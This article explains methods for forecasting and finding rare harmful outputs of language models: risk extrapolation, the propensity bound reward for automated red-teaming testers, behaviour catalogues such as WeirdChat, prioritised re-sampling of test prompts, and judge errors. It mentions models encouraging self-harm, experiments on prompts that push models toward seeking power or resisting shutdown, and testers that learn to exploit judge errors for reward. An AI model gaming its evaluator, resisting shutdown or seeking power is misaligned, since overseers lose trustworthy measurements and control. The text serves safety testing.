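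The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. If that share and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a typical factor of at least 3,000. Most of the probabilities were very small, however, so the average absolute error was still below 0.02.

Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The power-law forecast tended to overestimate the risk, but it was still too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

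The errors were much smaller when Jones and colleagues measured elicitation probabilities by sampling. They drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the answers that contained a telltale keyword. The typical error for the worst-query risk was only a factor of 1.5. But 100 samples can measure only probabilities of about 1% or more, and the 500 samples used for the hardest questions lower that limit only to 0.2%, which leaves less room for large errors. The method also required about a million answers per question, and it would count a refusal that mentioned the keyword as a failure.

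A further experiment examined whether some system prompts (standing instructions from the company that deploys the model) make a model more likely to seek power or resist being shut down. The typical error was a factor of 1.15, but it rose to about 1.5 when no system prompt in the test had made the model choose the bad option more than half the time. The questions were multiple choice, and a model may act differently in open-ended work.

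None of these experiments covered a deployment more than 1,000 times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think their method would extend to such cases, but checking this would take billions of prompts.

The forecasts also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts. An attacker who changes their approach after each refusal breaks this assumption, and so do customers who find new uses for the model.

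Even without such changes, a small test can miss a separate group of dangerous prompts. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 belongs to a group that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of them. The fit would then describe only the other prompts, and nothing in the test results would reveal the mistake. The fit might give the 0.017 from the table, while a deployment with 100,000 prompts would include about five that make the model fail half the time.

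### Measuring one prompt more cheaply

Sampling answers is the slow part of any method that counts every wording of a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues propose a more efficient way to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a single prompt.

*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* uses a variant of the tested model that complies with harmful requests more often. The method extrapolates along a path between the two models to predict how the original will behave. In the experiment, Qwen 3 4B, a small model, had refused each of a set of harmful requests 100 times. The task was to identify which of those requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method ranked the requests as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many samples, and better than importance sampling. The experiment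 tested only the ranking, so it provides more evidence about failure search than about risk estimation.

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, gives another name to risk estimation over a whole distribution of prompts.

### The propensity bound

Forecasting the worst-query risk doesn't identify the worst prompts. To find them, an automated tester needs a reward that increases as its prompts get closer to causing a failure, even before it has found one.

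One option is to write out a harmful answer and reward the tester for making that answer more likely. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) compares pairs of prompts and trains the tester to prefer the one that gives the chosen answer a higher probability. The reward is dense because every prompt gives the answer some probability. But training on these comparisons alone often makes the tester produce very similar prompts. Rewarding one exact wording also gives no credit for other answers that show the same behaviour.

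Transluce, a non-profit research lab, developed the *propensity bound* to reward any answer that shows the behaviour. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the lab's work, presents it as a remedy for sparse rewards. The method uses a second model, called the proposal model, that shows the behaviour readily. For a given prompt, let $p(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ under the tested model and $q(y)$ its probability under the proposal model. The judge gives the answer a score $s(y)$. The tester draws answers from the proposal model, and its reward is the average of

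$$s(y) + \log p(y) - \log q(y).$$

The reward is high if the answers show the behaviour and the tested model could plausibly have given them too. The tested model never has to produce such an answer itself.

To see why this is a sensible reward, suppose that $s(y)$ is 0 when an answer shows the behaviour and a large negative number when it doesn't. Then $e^{s(y)}$ is 1 for failures and almost 0 for everything else, and its average over the tested model's answers is very nearly the elicitation probability $P$. Importance sampling turns this into an average over the proposal model's answers:

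$$P \approx \sum_y p(y)\,e^{s(y)} = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,e^{s(y)} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,e^{s(y)}\right].$$

Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The average of 1 and 100 is 50.5, for example, whose base-10 logarithm is 1.7, while the average of their two logarithms is 1. Applying the inequality here gives

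$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,e^{s(y)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[s(y) + \log p(y) - \log q(y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the reward, so increasing the reward raises a lower bound on $\log P$. If the score has intermediate values for answers that partly show the behaviour, the same steps give a lower bound on how often and how strongly the model shows it.

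Suppose a new prompt raises $p(y)$ from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-7}$ while the score and $q(y)$ stay the same. The reward rises by $\log(10^{-7}/10^{-9}) = \log 100$, or about 4.6. Ordinary testing would not reveal this improvement, because even the better prompt needs 10 million answers on average to produce $y$. The propensity bound reflects it immediately, so the tester can keep changing the prompt in the same direction.

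### Where the bound misleads

The bound can be far below the true value. Suppose only two answers show the behaviour, and the tested model gives the first with probability $10^{-7}$ and the second with probability $10^{-13}$. The true elicitation probability is almost exactly $10^{-7}$. If the proposal model gives each answer half the time, the bound is $2 \times 10^{-10}$, which is 500 times too low. If the proposal model gives only the first answer, the bound is $10^{-7}$.

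A constant gap would be harmless in a search, but the gap varies from prompt to prompt. In the same example, a prompt that makes the first answer ten times as likely raises the elicitation probability tenfold and the reward by 1.2. A prompt that makes the second answer 10,000 times as likely raises the elicitation probability by only 1% but the reward by 4.6. The tester would therefore prefer the second prompt, although it is much less useful. The bound is tightest when the proposal model chooses among harmful answers in the same proportions as the tested model would.

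The tester also needs the tested model's token probabilities, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. If the proposal model doesn't show the behaviour either, the scores stay low and the original search problem remains.

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative close to the continuation approach in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*. They found that first training a tester on easier versions of a model exposed failures that direct training missed, though the propensity bound did better when the tester trained on many behaviours together.

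### Failures in ordinary conversations

Transluce trained its testers to write realistic prompts rather than strings of symbols that no user would type. The tested models were versions of Llama, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, according to a summary of the research on *3b1b Talent*, a page where the mathematics educator behind 3Blue1Brown introduces research organisations to potential recruits. The testers found behaviours that nobody had known about. For example, some models encouraged self-harm in reply to prompts that seemed ordinary.

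The bound concerns the probability of an answer once someone has sent the prompt, not how many people will send it. Schwettmann makes this point and suggests measuring behaviour on real user data, or building simulated users realistic enough to stand in for real ones. Without such a step, the method is suited to finding failures but not to estimating risk.

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a later project from the same lab, gives a better idea of what such searches find. It catalogues over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six openly available models, each triggered by a single message. Many of the messages look harmless. When one user asked for a good kitchen grout cleaner, the model answered and then made a sexual advance. Another model replied in Russian to an ethics question in English.

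Some searches used the models' internals to evolve a prompt towards a behaviour, while others generated and tested many prompts. Chowdhury and colleagues then sampled many more answers to estimate how often each behaviour occurred. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of answers and others in nearly all of them. A tester who has the right prompt can therefore see these failures within a few hundred samples, and the main difficulty is finding the prompt. The catalogue shows that the failures exist, but the number of patterns in it depends partly on how hard the researchers looked.

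Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of user queries instead of single prompts. A category is general enough that real users will send queries in it, but specific enough to cause failures reliably. This helps with the missing information about users, because a developer can check how much of its traffic falls into a category, while an exact prompt may never recur.

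The answers need to be realistic too. *BLOOM-WILT* steers a model towards a behaviour by combining, at every token, the model's normal probabilities with its probabilities when instructed to show the behaviour. It excludes tokens that the model would normally be very unlikely to choose. It produced stronger examples than the standard version of the same auditing tool in 30 of the 32 combinations of four small models and eight behaviours.

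In one comparison, the least likely token had a normal probability of about 1%, compared with 0.002% for repeated sampling with the standard tool. The average over tokens was about 40%. These figures suggest that the answers are plausible token by token, but they can't be turned into a failure rate, because a hundred tokens at 40% each have a joint probability of about $10^{-40}$, as do many ordinary paragraphs. Some of the test scenarios were also contrived, so a capable model might have recognised them as tests.

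### Choosing which prompts to test again

Many developers have a fixed set of test prompts and sample only a few answers to each. If a prompt causes a failure 1% of the time, five samples will miss it 95% of the time. More samples would reveal the failure, but sampling every prompt many times takes a lot of compute.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) trained a failure predictor to choose which prompts to sample more. They started with 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a set of safety tests, and drew five answers to each from two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They then trained a classifier to predict failures from the wording and meaning of the prompts. To rate each prompt, they used a classifier trained without any results for that prompt or for others with the same intent.

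They then ranked the prompts that had passed all five times and drew 150 new answers to each to find which had hidden failures.

| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unsafe answers, 5 samples per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Share of unsafe answers, 150 samples per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 5 samples | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 150 samples | 1,554 | 290 |
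| Hidden failures among prompts that first passed | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| Hidden failures among the 10% with the highest ratings | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| Gain over choosing prompts at random | 2.54 times | 1.87 times |

The first two rows show that five samples per prompt were enough to measure the overall failure rate but missed many of the prompts responsible. Taking 150 samples revealed twice as many of these prompts for Qwen and over three times as many for Gemma.

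The predictor moderately reduces the number of answers needed to find a hidden failure. For Qwen, drawing 150 answers to each of the 493 highest-rated prompts (about 74,000 answers in total) exposes 201 hidden failures, or one per 370 answers. Choosing prompts at random would take about 940 answers per hidden failure.

A simpler score, the average similarity of a prompt to the five most similar prompts that had already failed, did nearly as well. Ranking prompts by it gave a gain of 2.40 times for Qwen and 1.68 times for Gemma. A tester could start with this score, which doesn't require training a classifier. Prompt length was unreliable, as it gave a gain of 1.64 times for Gemma but did worse than random choice for Qwen.

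This predictor learns from the tested model's own failures, so it has the same limit as direct fitting for robots. The first stage produced roughly 2,100 unsafe answers from Qwen and 180 from Gemma, but a model that failed as rarely as the humanoid would probably have produced none. The second stage can also miss rare failures. With 150 samples, a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 78% chance of failing at least once, but one that fails 0.1% of the time has only a 14% chance. The method finds failures that five samples miss, but it is very unlikely to find failures that appear once in a million answers.

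### Errors in the judge

All of these methods depend on a judge, or a keyword in its place, to decide what counts as a failure. Broadwater and Broadwater checked their judge by having one of them score 200 answers without seeing its verdicts. The judge and the human agreed on 80% of the answers. Of the answers the judge called failures, the human also called 81.1% failures. The judge caught 76.0% of the failures the human found.

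These percentages imply that the human found 96 failures among the 200 answers, and that the judge wrongly flagged 17 of the other 104, or 16%. The judge can't have wrongly flagged answers that often in the main experiment, because it flagged only 0.63% of all Gemma's answers. The 200 answers must have contained far more failures or difficult cases than usual, so the check doesn't show how often the judge flags an ordinary safe answer.

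That rate matters because each prompt has 150 chances to trigger a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 4,000, about 3.7% of completely safe prompts would appear to have a hidden failure, close to the 3.8% that Broadwater and Broadwater found for Gemma. To produce all of Qwen's 16%, the judge would have to wrongly flag about one safe answer in 860. The predictor's success doesn't show that the hidden failures are real, since a classifier could also learn which prompts tend to cause the judge to make errors. A person could settle the question for Gemma by reading the flagged answers behind its 214 hidden failures.

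Judge errors do more damage in an automated search because the search favours whatever earns a reward. When failures are as rare as the humanoid's falls, even an accurate judge can flag more safe answers than harmful ones. A tester trained on the judge's verdicts will learn to write more prompts that trigger these false positives, and its measured success rate will rise while it finds no real failures. The propensity bound doesn't prevent this, since the judge's score is part of the reward.

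Chowdhury and colleagues ran into this problem while building their catalogue. Their first judge for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful. They report that automated searches often exploit such gaps, especially when the real behaviour is hard to produce.

Their remedy was to turn each definition into a series of yes-or-no questions and revise it in rounds. In each round, a person labelled answers that the search had found, and a language model rewrote the questions wherever the judge had disagreed with the person. This continued until the two matched consistently. (The judge was Gemma 4 31B, which was also one of the six tested models, so it scored some of its own answers.)

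Reviewing a search's findings corrects false alarms better than it corrects missed failures. A harmful answer that the judge passes earns no reward, so the search moves away from it and a human reviewer is unlikely to see it. To look for these answers, a person can read a random sample of those the judge passed. If a sample of 300 contains no failures, the rule of three puts the share of failures among passed answers below 1% with 95% confidence. That limit is still higher than the 0.63% of Gemma's answers that the judge flagged.
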